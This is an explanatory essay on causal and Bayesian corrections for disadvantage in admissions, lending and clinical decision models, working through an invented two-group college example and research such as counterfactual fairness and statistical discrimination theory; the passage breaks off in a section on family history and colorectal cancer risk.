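# Causal and Bayesian corrections for disadvantage in decision models, and their limits

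## How selection models disadvantage people, and where they can be corrected

Colleges, lenders and hospitals often have more applicants than they can serve, and many use statistical models to choose among them. A college wants to know who will graduate, a bank who will repay, and a hospital who most needs a place on a care programme. These models score some people too low for reasons outside their control. One applicant may have attended a school whose transcripts admissions officers don't recognise, while another may have repaid every loan but borrowed only from relatives. Other people are never scored, because they could not pay for a test or saw no doctor who might have referred them. Researchers in economics, law, statistics and computer science have proposed several ways to alter the models to compensate, but they disagree about which ones help disadvantaged people.

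A decision model is a rule that turns facts about a person into a score or a decision. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes two algorithms. The "trainer" searches past data for the rule that best predicts some outcome, and the "screener" is that rule. People decide what goes into the trainer, and most corrections begin with those decisions.

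Five parts of the model can be changed. The target is the outcome to predict, such as graduation or default. The feature set is the list of facts the model uses about each person, and the weights set how strongly each fact affects the score. The error measure sets how much each kind of mistake counts. The threshold is the score at which a person is selected. The threshold depends on the error measure, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. If lending to a defaulter costs a bank as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the cheapest rule is to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. If defaults cost more, the threshold rises. A college with a fixed number of places has less freedom, since its threshold is wherever the places run out.

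The target a model predicts deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that it is tempting to reduce a university's goals to the future grades of the students it admits. The stakes are higher in health care, where *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes a system that used the cost of care as its target, which produced avoidable racial disparities.

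The list of five choices omits who gets scored. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) counts this as a design decision, alongside the target and the inputs. It is easy to forget because a model can pass every fairness check on the people it scores even when, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, the process that determined who was scored is unfair.

### Four routes from disadvantage to a lower chance

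Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, split a person's path to a decision into stages. People are born with some potential, their lives turn part of it into ability, and an institution then measures that ability with CVs, grades or interviews. Unequal schools and family connections can open a gap between potential and ability, which the authors call "life's bias". Measurement can open a second gap, between ability and the record. This second gap needs dividing further, because a measurement can be wrong in two different ways or missing altogether. Together with life's bias, this makes four routes to disadvantage.

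A feature has mean bias when its values for a group are too low on average. For instance, referees tend to write weaker letters for women and for under-represented groups. Credit files that count only loans from formal institutions have the same fault, since immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally. Mean bias is most troublesome in the target, because training treats the target as the truth. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets by relabelling some of a disadvantaged group's good outcomes as bad in the training data, then checking the models against clean data. They found that these false labels, combined with features that reveal group membership, could do far more harm than having too few of the group's members in the training data.

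A feature may also be noisier for one group without being too low on average. It is then less informative, because it tracks ability less closely. For example, colleges know how to read a transcript from a school that sends them twenty applicants a year, but they can't tell whether a transcript from an unfamiliar school belongs to a brilliant student or a mediocre one.

Access barriers also disadvantage people, by keeping them from obtaining a feature, a record or a place in the applicant pool. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites an estimate by Hyman that for every ten poor students who score as ready for college on the SAT or ACT, the two main American admissions tests, another five would do so but take neither. A college that requires a test score excludes those five from its applicant pool. Ceccon and colleagues'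 finding that underrepresentation does comparatively little harm does not apply to this kind of exclusion. They removed people from the training data but kept them in the test data, so the model still scored everyone.

Finally, earlier deprivation may have lowered attainment itself. A student whose school taught no calculus may know less calculus, and even a perfect test would show this, so better measurement cannot correct the disadvantage. Whether a college should compensate for it is a moral question, and Hertweck and colleagues do not assume that every case of life's bias is an injustice.

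In real data the four are hard to tell apart. Barocas and colleagues discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and about 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Yet four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The original study concluded that the admissions committees were not at fault and attributed the gap to earlier life, in which women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields. That may be right, but the admissions data also fit other explanations. Some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly, which discouraged them from applying. That would be an access barrier the university itself created. Or the women who still applied to engineering may have been better qualified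 than the men, in which case equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination.

### A college with two groups

An invented example is useful because we know the truth in it. A college admits 10% of its applicants, who come from two equally large groups, A and B. It wants the most skilled students but sees only grades and a test score, each of which equals skill plus some error. This is a small version of the model that Garg and colleagues use.

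| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | mean 100, standard deviation 10 | mean 100, standard deviation 10 |
| Noise in grades (variance) | 100 | 300 |
| Noise in test (variance) | 100 | 100 |
| Mean bias of test | none | 10 points too low |
| Access to test | everyone | some cannot sit it |

This example includes the first three routes: the test underestimates B's skill, grades are noisier for B, and some members of B have no test score. It excludes the fourth by assuming that skill is equally distributed in both groups. Under that assumption, any gap between the groups' scores is an error, but a real college can't take this for granted.

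If the college could observe skill directly, it would admit applicants with skill above 112.8, take equal numbers from A and B, and have a class with an average skill of 117.5. If instead everyone can sit the test and the college ranks applicants by raw score, B gets about 22% of the places.

Ranking on raw grades has a less obvious flaw. It gives B about 69% of the places because B's grades are more spread out, so more of them land at the very top by luck. But B's best students are less likely to get in than equally skilled students from A. At a skill of 130, a B student gets in 68% of the time and an A student 79%. Admitted B students average 108 in skill and admitted A students 114, a difference that a careless observer would probably attribute to the groups themselves.

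### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

The usual first proposal is to delete the protected attribute, a trait such as race, gender or disability that is a suspect basis for unequal treatment. American credit law requires lenders to leave such traits out of their models. Deletion prevents a model from deducting points for group membership itself, but none of the four routes requires the model to have data on anyone's group. In the college example, the raw test ranking never used group membership, and B still got 22% of the places.

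Worse, deleting the group column can remove the information needed to correct the disadvantage. The college has to know who belongs to B to add ten points to B's test scores or to trust B's grades less. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that only an algorithm with access to race can detect that students from one group earn better college grades than their teachers' letters suggest, and adjust for it. Deleting the column also does nothing for a student who never sat the test, because she has no row in the table. And if deprivation has lowered someone's attainment, the other features still reflect the lower attainment.

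Those other features often reveal the group anyway. Postcodes help predict race, first names help predict sex, and many weak clues together allow a good guess. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* illustrates this with 5,000 simulated people. With the protected attribute in the model, the two groups' average predicted chances of a good outcome differ by 0.105, about the true difference. Without it they differ by 0.147, but the second model also omits the variable for true ability. A rough calculation puts the gap at about 0.04 if only the attribute is removed. Deleting the attribute is therefore not a correction, since it can overstate or understate a real difference depending on what else is in the model.

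### Causal graphs and Bayes' rule

Much of the argument over better corrections uses one of two tools. One is the causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. For the college, arrows run from skill to grades and to the test score, and from those two to the decision. The test's mean bias needs another arrow, directly from group to test score. At Berkeley, an arrow would run from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission, which makes department a "mediator", a step on the way from cause to effect. A causal graph lets us distinguish observing from intervening, which a table of data alone does not. Barocas and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people exercise. Of those who don't, a third become overweight and a third, independently, develop heart disease. Heart disease then affects one person in six overall and one in three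 among the overweight, so observing that someone is overweight is informative about their risk. Making everyone overweight would leave the rate at one in six, because in this population weight does not cause heart disease. Lack of exercise is the common cause, or "confounder", of both. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, give the usual notation, in which P(y | x) is the chance of y among people observed to have x, and P(y | do(x)) is its chance if someone intervened to set x. How an applicant would have scored without her disadvantage is a question about intervening, and the answer depends on having drawn the right arrows.

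Bayes' rule revises an estimate when new evidence comes in. For bell-shaped quantities, the new estimate is a weighted average of what the college expected before opening the file (the "prior") and what the file shows, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. Skill among applicants has the same variance as the noise in A students' grades, so the two get equal weight, and an A student with a grade of 120 is estimated at 110, halfway between the average of 100 and the grade. The noise in B students' grades has three times the variance, so the grade gets only a quarter of the weight, and a B student with the same grade is estimated at 105. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. It gives the best guess available, but that guess is too low for a B student whose skill really is 120. Mean bias is much easier to correct, because the college can add ten points to a B student's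 test score and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

### Four positions

On the causal view, disadvantage should have no effect on the decision. The best-known form of this view, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person get the same decision she would have got with a different protected attribute. On the Bayesian view, the model should keep its target but account for the known bias and noise in each person's evidence. Others would change the model's target, error measure or threshold. Critics of all three approaches object that a better score doesn't help people who are kept from being scored at all, and that the barriers themselves have to be removed.

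## Causal corrections that remove the effect of disadvantage from a decision

On the causal view, a college should decide about each applicant as if the unfair influences on her record had never happened. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, illustrate the idea with a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, tend to prefer them. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so they pay more because of their taste in colour. The insurer can correct this by including race in the model and subtracting the part of the preference for red that race explains, so that only the part that indicates aggressive driving affects the price.

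That insurer is mistaken about accidents, and better data would show it. The case for the causal view is stronger where the prediction is accurate. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from some group, and people without jobs default on loans more often. A bank that refuses to lend to them may have predicted correctly, but its refusal disadvantages them a second time because of an employer's prejudice. Fairness tests that compare a model's predictions with outcomes can miss this, because the prejudice helped to determine the outcomes.

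An obvious objection is that the prejudice will continue after the bank makes the loan. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), a co-author of the original paper, grants that a business owner who faces prejudice is more likely to fail, but thinks it fatalistic to leave the matter there. Refusing the loan seems kind mainly because the applicant would bear most of the cost of failure. Governments or charities could cover part of that cost, and a demanding university course could let struggling students transfer to one that suits them better. The bank could also use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank everyone else by the corrected score. This is a good answer where such schemes exist, but elsewhere a borrower whose business fails still owes the money.

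### The definition and the three steps

Write A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other features and Ŷ for the model's prediction. U stands for background factors, such as talent or luck, that nothing else in the model affects. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

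P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if her attribute had been a′ and her background factors had stayed the same. Both sides of the equation start from her actual record, so the definition compares her with herself under a different attribute, rather than with another person who has the same record. Some critics doubt that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race, but in the college example, belonging to group B can mean having attended a certain kind of school.

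The definition sets no standard of accuracy, and as Silva points out, a coin flip satisfies it. The college still has to look for the most accurate of the fair predictions.

In the invented college, a test score equals skill plus luck, minus ten points for anyone in group B. Suppose an applicant from group B scores 105. The first step, which Kusner and colleagues call abduction, is to infer her background factors from her record. Her skill and luck must add up to 115. The college can't tell how much of that is skill, but it needs only the sum. The second step, action, is to change her group to A and leave her skill and luck the same. The last step, prediction, is to recompute her features, which gives a test score of 115. In harder cases, the record does not determine the background factors, and the first step gives a range of values with a probability for each.

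Suppose everyone sits the test and the college ranks applicants by raw score, with a threshold of about 114 for a place. She misses out with 105 but would have scored 115 and got in if she were not in group B, so the ranking is not counterfactually fair. Adding ten points to every B score fixes this, since she then has 115 whichever group she belongs to. She still doesn't get in, because the rest of group B also gains ten points and the threshold rises to about 118. A B applicant who scored 110 does gain a place, with a corrected score of 120.

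### Three ways to build the model

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of the protected attribute in the causal graph. They suggest three ways of finding such variables. The simplest is to use only observed features that the attribute doesn't affect. This requires little causal knowledge, but few features usually qualify. In the college, no features qualify, because belonging to B lowers test scores and adds noise to grades.

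The modeller can also assume a hidden variable, such as ability, that helps cause the observed features but is unaffected by the attribute. The modeller estimates this variable for each person, allowing for the attribute's effect on the features, and predicts from the estimate alone. Alternatively, the modeller can assume that each feature is the sum of the attribute's effect and a personal remainder, called a residual, and predict from the residuals. B applicants average 90 on the test and A applicants average 100, so the B applicant with 105 has a residual of 15, the same as an A applicant with 115. Using residuals keeps more of the information in each feature but requires stronger assumptions about how the feature came about.

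Kusner and colleagues tested these methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year law grades from undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. They believed race and sex had affected all of these, so they had no unaffected features to use. For the hidden-variable model, they assumed that a student's "knowledge" follows a bell curve and combines with race and sex to produce the undergraduate grades, LSAT score and first-year grades. For the residual model, they predicted undergraduate grades and LSAT scores from race and sex and kept the differences between the actual and predicted values. They fitted every model on 80% of the students and measured its errors on the rest.

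| Model | What it predicts from | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | undergraduate grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | undergraduate grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Residual | residuals of undergraduate grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Hidden variable | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two corrected models have errors 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. If Kusner and colleagues are right that race and sex affect first-year grades too, this increase probably overstates the drawback of the correction, because a model that leaves out that influence will fit those grades less well by design.

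To check the uncorrected models for fairness, they simulated students from the hidden-variable model and compared the predictions when the students' race or sex was changed. Changing race altered the predictions of both the full and the unaware model, though the unaware model's predictions changed less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had little effect on grades and LSAT scores in the fitted model. The check is informative about the two uncorrected models only if the hidden-variable model is true, and it could not have revealed a fault in that model.

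A later re-run in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) found a fault in the residual model by testing the method's assumption that the residuals are unrelated to race and sex. The LSAT residuals clearly failed the test. If they had followed the same distribution in all four combinations of race and sex, the probability of differences at least as large as those observed would have been about 3 in 10^18. The estimated knowledge variable easily passed the same test. Subtracting an average effect evidently left some of the influence of race and sex in the residuals, which may partly explain the residual model's better accuracy.

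### Replacing the features

The software package fairadapt corrects the data before anyone fits a model. It replaces each person's features with the values they would have had in a chosen baseline group, and an ordinary prediction model can then use these values. To calculate them, fairadapt assumes that each person would hold the same rank in the baseline group as in their own. The applicant who scored 105 on the test did better than 86% of group B, so fairadapt gives her a score of 115, which is higher than the scores of 86% of group A.

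When there are several features, the package works through the causal graph from causes to effects. If schooling affects test scores, the package adapts schooling first. It then ranks each person's test score among people in her own group with the same schooling, and replaces it with the score at that rank among people in the baseline group who have her adapted schooling. It adapts the outcomes in the training data in the same way. The modeller can exempt features she considers fair.

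Keeping people's ranks assumes that each person would have had the same rank in the other group. This does no harm with the college's test, where the two groups' scores differ by exactly ten points at every rank. It is harder to justify for grades, which are noisier in group B, with a standard deviation of 20 against 14 in group A. A group B student with a grade of 120 is one standard deviation above her group's average, so her adapted grade is 114. But she might have had different luck in another school. The previous section used Bayes' rule to show that the best estimate of her skill is 105, and with a fresh draw of luck her grade in group A would have averaged 105. The college can't find out which assumption about luck is right by collecting more grades, because no student has a grade from both groups.

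### Which paths are unfair

The methods so far remove all effects of the protected attribute on a person's record, which may be too much. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues argue that if women at Berkeley freely chose departments that reject most applicants, the resulting gap in admission rates is acceptable, and the university should correct only for any direct effect of sex on the decision. Path-specific fairness allows for this by applying the counterfactual requirement only to the causal routes that someone has judged unfair. Carey and Wu explain that separating direct effects from indirect ones isn't enough, because an indirect effect can mix fair routes with unfair ones.

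*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "resolving" variables from "proxies". A resolving variable is one through which the attribute may legitimately influence the decision, as department choice was on the view above. A proxy is a feature, such as a name, that stands in for the attribute and should not influence the decision. The paper also shows that fairness criteria based only on observed data cannot determine whether an attribute influences a prediction by a route that no resolving variable accounts for. Determining this requires assuming a causal graph.

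Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect that travels along "disallowed" pathways. They fit the model that best matches the data while limiting the size of that effect. Their method averages over some of the features on those pathways. Chiappa (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objects that this discards those features' information about the individual. In the college example, this would be like ignoring an applicant's test score when the college could add ten points to it.

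A small change to the three-step computation keeps that information. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes the changed computation as two passes through the graph. On the first pass, the modeller computes every variable from the background factors with the attribute at one value. On the second, she changes the attribute and recomputes each variable, using a cause's new value if that cause reaches the variable along an unfair path and its first-pass value otherwise.

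A variation on the college example shows how much depends on the choice of paths. Suppose group B's members know less because their schools taught less, which accounts for five of the ten missing points, and the test wrongly deducts the other five. The graph now has two paths from group to test score, one through learning and one direct, but the scores are the same as before.

| Paths the college judges unfair | Raw score of 105 becomes | Raw score of 110 becomes | Threshold | B's share of places |
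|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 105 | 110 | 114 | 22% |
| Biased test only | 110 | 115 | 116 | 35% |
| Biased test and lost learning | 115 | 120 | 118 | 50% |

The applicant with a raw score of 110 gets in only if the college counts her lost learning as unfair. Two admissions officers could agree about the graph, the size of every effect and the facts of her case, and still disagree about whether to admit her. One might argue that she will sit in the same first-year classes as everyone else, where five points of missing knowledge will hurt her, while the other might reply that she didn't choose her school. Kilbertus's later work, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes marking the variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls". In the Berkeley case, someone who believed that hostile departments had driven women away could accept the graph in Kusner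 and colleagues' appendix and still call the path through department choice unfair.

### Whether the method amounts to equal selection rates

When the college judges both paths unfair, each group gets half the places. Rosenblatt and Witter would expect this result because they argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same as demographic parity. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so any threshold selects the same share of each group. If they are right, a causal graph is unnecessary, and a college could instead rank applicants within each group and admit the same share from the top of each.

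One half of their argument is sound in the basic case. If a prediction depends only on background factors, and those factors have the same distribution in every group, then the prediction does too. Silva accepts this but says it doesn't hold for path-specific versions. For example, the middle row of the table above satisfies path-specific fairness but gives B 35% of the places.

The dispute is about the other half, the claim that anyone can turn a prediction with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. In their one-line proof, Rosenblatt and Witter define each person's hidden background factor as the prediction for that person, then predict that factor. Changing the person's group then leaves the prediction unchanged, because the factor stays the same by definition.

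Silva replies that labelling a number a cause doesn't make it one. His counterexample is a score standardised within each group, which has demographic parity by construction. Whether a person would have kept her standardised score in the other group depends on how closely her two possible results are correlated, and nobody observes both. The B student with a grade of 120 is one standard deviation above her group's average. If people keep their ranks, she would also have been one standard deviation above the average in group A, and standardised grades treat her fairly. If her luck were instead drawn again in group A, she would on average have been only about a third of a standard deviation above it, and standardised grades are not counterfactually fair.

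Silva has the stronger argument in this exchange. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they start without a causal model and build one of their choice, and their theorem holds for a model built that way. But a college wants to know what would have happened to its applicants, and a causal model chosen to produce the desired answer can't show that.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss. On the law school data, two simple methods that rank people within their groups had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the hidden-variable model. The simple methods also keep each group's members in their original order, while the causal models considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Silva answers that there is no reason to preserve an order that came from an unfair prediction. That is a fair point about the order, but it doesn't address the simple methods' slightly smaller errors.

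Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people of the same underlying ability. The proof assumes that ability is independent of group, that the features reveal it exactly, and that a person's luck would have been drawn afresh had they been in a different group. Under these assumptions, equal overall selection rates across groups are necessary for counterfactual fairness but not sufficient.

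If the college in the example admits the top 10% of each group by grades, it achieves demographic parity, and A and B get equal numbers of places. But it treats equally able students differently depending on their group. Among students with a skill of 130, 88% of those from A get in but only 60% of those from B, because B's grades are noisier.

Generali Lince and colleagues also derive the most accurate prediction that meets their condition. They use an ordinary prediction to rank each student among members of her own group with the same ability, then average the predictions at that rank in every group, weighted by group size. Suppose a student is at the 70th percentile, where the prediction is 60 in her group and 70 in the other. If the groups are equally large, her new prediction is 65.

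On the law school data, they compared their method with one that enforces only overall parity. When they estimated ability much as Kusner and colleagues had, overall parity cut the gap between equally able people to 8.8% of its original size, and their method cut it to 0.9%. Both raised the error by about 5%. When they estimated ability with a neural network instead, overall parity made the gap more than sixteen times larger, while their method cut it to a fifth of its original size.

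In the second comparison, however, "equally able" partly meant equal on a measure that race had influenced. Predictions from the neural network's estimate of ability alone still showed 69% of the original overall difference between Black and white students, a figure that would have been close to zero if the estimate had been independent of race. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias can persist in such a case. The method also needs a lot of data. The guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion as the cube root of the sample size grows, so halving it takes about eight times as many people.

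### When nobody knows the graph

These corrections depend on having the right causal graph and the right equations to go with it. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 possible graphs. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments, and they advise treating any causal model as provisional.

One response is to use many graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) resample the data repeatedly and run a search algorithm on each sample to find graphs that fit it. The analyst can rule out some arrows in advance, such as any from a feature to race. For each resulting graph, they compute each person's counterfactual features and check whether the model's decision changes. They then report the rate of changed decisions, with a range showing how much it varies across graphs.

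They tried this on court records from Broward County, Florida, with a logistic regression that predicted reoffending without using race. They assumed only that race, age and sex come before a person's criminal record and do not cause one another. Among white defendants whom the regression classed as unlikely to reoffend, about 27% (range 24.5% to 29.1%) would have been classed as likely to reoffend if they had been Black. If the assumptions are correct, leaving race out did not make the model counterfactually fair, and they could show this without knowing the exact causal graph.

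Their simulated data show how much that proviso matters. With no assumptions, 21% of a logistic regression's negative decisions would have turned positive (range zero to 60%). When the analyst specified that the protected attribute came before the two other features, the share rose to 58% (range 50% to 67%). When the analyst forbade a direct arrow from the attribute to one of those features, it fell to 0.4% (range zero to 7%). The last two results contradict each other, yet both ranges are fairly narrow. A narrow range shows that the remaining graphs give similar estimates, possibly because the analyst has excluded the true graph.

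To predict only from features that the attribute doesn't affect, a modeller needs to know which features are downstream of it, not the full causal graph. Search algorithms often leave this unclear for some features. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that she can still achieve counterfactual fairness as if she knew the whole graph, provided nothing else in the graph causes the attribute. That assumption is reasonable for sex or race in many datasets. But the result helps most with an approach that often leaves no features to predict from, as happened for the law schools.

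Both of these methods assume that no hidden factor affects several variables, and that the people in the data are not a selected group. College applicants are a selected group. Suppose only the stronger students in group B manage to take the test, and their scores average 100, the same as group A's. A college that estimates the effect of group membership from those scores will find none and add no points, although the test still lowers each B student's score by ten points.

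Silva discusses a similar example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, in which a student has a disability that halves her study time but still manages to apply to law school. She is probably exceptional, but so are the other applicants with that disability, and a model that compares her with them may estimate that she would have been an average applicant without it. Silva answers that a counterfactually fair model can take her achievement into account. In the college's terms, a B applicant with 105 would have scored 115 in A, while an A applicant with 105 would have scored 95 in B. Any prediction that rises with both of a person's possible scores will rank the B applicant higher. That is correct, but the college must already know about the ten-point difference, which it could not have learned from the applicants' scores.

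## Bayesian corrections that reread the evidence about disadvantaged people

An admissions officer who takes the Bayesian view wants to know how skilled an applicant is, and she treats disadvantage as something that affects the evidence of that skill. She doesn't need to know how the applicant would have scored without the disadvantage. If a test scores students from group B ten points too low, a 110 from a B student is evidence of the same skill as a 120 from an A student, so an officer who ranks the A student higher has misread the scores.

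This view is attractive because the college can still look for the most skilled students, and its staff needn't agree on which influences in a person's life were unfair. In the invented college, adding ten points to B's test scores raises the average skill of the class from 111.7 to 112.4, because the college had been turning away better students than some of those it admitted.

The Bayesian and causal corrections for the test are both ten points. They differ in how they treat noise, because a Bayesian estimate also depends on how much the college can trust each score.

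### An employer with one test score

The idea comes from labour economics. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, described an employer who can't observe a worker's skill, and so combines a test score with what she knows about the worker's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write her best estimate as

estimated skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score.

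Here γ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill rather than error. The group average doesn't affect the employer's estimate if the test is perfect (γ = 1), and is all the employer has to go on if the test is useless (γ = 0).

Phelps offered this to explain unequal treatment, not to correct it. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) distinguish two ways the formula treats people with the same score differently. If one group has a lower average, its members get lower estimates at every score. If the averages are equal but the test is noisier for one group, that group's high scorers get lower estimates than people with the same scores in the other group, and its low scorers get higher ones.

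According to Aigner and Cain, Phelps mostly assumed instead that test scores were equally noisy for both races but that skill varied more among Black workers, which makes the test more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the SAT had predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. But a University of California task force, which Garg and colleagues quote, reported in 2020 that test scores predicted better for under-represented groups. A college would have to measure how reliable its own evidence is for each group before it could apply the formula with confidence.

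### Several features at once

Garg and colleagues extend Phelps's formula to any number of features. Let m be the average skill among applicants and V its variance. For each feature k, let xₖ be the applicant's value, bₖ the feature's mean bias for her group, and vₖ the variance of its noise for her group. The best estimate of her skill is

[ m/V + Σ (xₖ − bₖ)/vₖ ] ÷ [ 1/V + Σ 1/vₖ ].

The college starts from the average, m. It subtracts each feature's bias. The bias in B's test scores is minus ten, so the college adds ten to them. It then weights each corrected value by the feature's precision, 1/vₖ, which measures how informative the feature is, and divides by the total of the weights.

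In the example, the average, A's grades and everyone's test scores each have a weight of 1, while B's grades have a weight of 1/3. (These weights are the precisions multiplied by 100, which doesn't affect the result.) With grades of 120 alone, the estimates are the same as before, 110 for an A student and 105 for a B student. If both then take the test, and the A student scores 120 and the B student 110, which the college corrects to 120, the estimates rise to 340/3, about 113.3, for the A student and 260/(7/3), about 111.4, for the B student. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.9 because the test is equally informative about both students, which is one reason that dropping a test can hurt the group it was supposed to help.

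Whole classes look like this under the different rankings:

| The college ranks by | B's share of places | Average skill of class | Chance of a place at skill 130, group A | Chance of a place at skill 130, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 69% | 109.8 | 79% | 68% |
| Bayesian estimate from grades | 31% | 110.8 | 93% | 48% |
| Raw test score | 22% | 111.7 | 94% | 72% |
| Test score with bias removed | 50% | 112.4 | 88% | 88% |
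| Bayesian estimate from grades and test | 46% | 113.8 | 98% | 92% |

The second row shows that applying Bayes' rule can hurt the disadvantaged. When the college has only grades, reading them correctly improves the class by a point but cuts B's share by more than half. The estimate discounts the luck that had favoured B under raw grades, but it also discounts the grades of brilliant B students, whose chance of a place falls from 68% to 48%. Removing mean bias helps B, but allowing for noise hurts B's strongest applicants unless the college also finds better evidence about them.

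### Noise stays in the estimate

Knowing the average error lets the college subtract a bias but not noise, because it can't tell whether a particular applicant was lucky or unlucky. Garg and colleagues prove that as long as a selective college has less precise information about B, it will admit a smaller share of B students than of A students, even though the groups are equally skilled and the college makes the best possible use of its data. The B students it admits will also be slightly weaker on average than the A students it admits, because it fails to find some of B's best.

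With both grades and test scores, B students above a skill of about 104 are less likely to get in than equally skilled A students. The gap is widest at a skill of about 120, where 76% of A students and 61% of B students get in. It shrinks at higher skill levels because exceptional students look good even on a noisy record.

Reserving half the places for B doesn't solve this. The college would take enough B students but still miss many of the highly skilled ones. At a skill of 120, a B student would have a 64% chance of admission, compared with 73% for a student in the other group. This difference would disappear if the college had one more measure of B students' skill, with a noise variance of 150, because its information about the two groups would then be equally precise.

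Competition makes this disadvantage worse. Fang and Moro describe a result by Cornell and Welch, in which an employer receives more signals about one group than about the other. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that the better-measured group takes every job approaches one. The same effect begins to appear in the invented college, where B's share would fall from 46% to about 38% if the college admitted 1% of applicants instead of 10%.

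### Does shrinkage judge people by their group?

A student from group B with grades of 120 could fairly complain that she earned the same grades as the student from group A, but the college marked her down five points because other people in her group have erratic records. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar worry about racial profiling in medicine, where a patient's estimated risk depends on averages for her race. Some institutions have removed race from their formulas.

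Aigner and Cain answer that a test score is group evidence too. An employer who relies on a score of 120 relies on how other people with that score turned out. If she pays every college graduate the same wage, she treats each of them as the average graduate. Apart from skill itself, which nobody can see, it is hard to name a characteristic that is purely a person's own in the sense the complaint requires.

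They also point out that the errors balance out within each group. In the college, a student with a skill of 120 can expect an estimate of 113.3 in A and 111.4 in B, while a student with a skill of 80 can expect 86.7 in A and 88.6 in B. If an employer pays workers what she thinks they are worth, B's weaker workers gain as much as its stronger workers lose, and the two groups earn the same on average.

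I find the first reply convincing and the second much less so for a college.

Strong students who are underrated lose their places, and overrating weak students doesn't offset this loss because they still don't get in.

Even sensible discounting can also create a real difference in skill between groups that start out equal. In a model by Lundberg and Startz that Fang and Moro set out, workers decide how much to invest in their skills before employers see a noisy signal of those skills. The noisier the signal, the less an employer's estimate rises when a worker improves, and the less the worker gains by improving. If employers saw only grades as noisy as those in the example, B workers would get half the reward for the same investment and would invest half as much.

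Part of the complaint disappears if the college chooses its groups more carefully. If group B's grades are noisy because the college doesn't know certain schools, it can adjust for the school, and the discount no longer applies to a group B student from a familiar school.

A harder problem is deciding which average to shrink towards. B students average 90 on the test, and the example stipulates that the test is at fault. From a test score of 110 alone, a college that corrects for this bias would estimate a B student's skill at 110. A college that instead believed the test, and concluded that B's average skill was 90, would estimate it at 100. So a poor starting point can raise a person's estimate if it depressed her score, or lower it if it depressed her skill. B's grades average 100, which suggests that the test is at fault, but only if the grades are unbiased. Aigner and Cain note that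 employers can check their estimates against later performance. A college can do this too, though only for the students it admitted.

### Family history and cancer risk

Family history helps doctors judge a patient's risk of colorectal cancer, but several studies have found that doctors record it better for White patients. A record with no family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient, who may not have known about a relative's cancer or may not have been asked. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines what happens when a model can take this difference into account. The study used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from twelve southeastern American states, 69% of them Black. Only 5.9% of the Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of the White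 participants, although a slightly larger share of the Black participants developed the disease within ten years.

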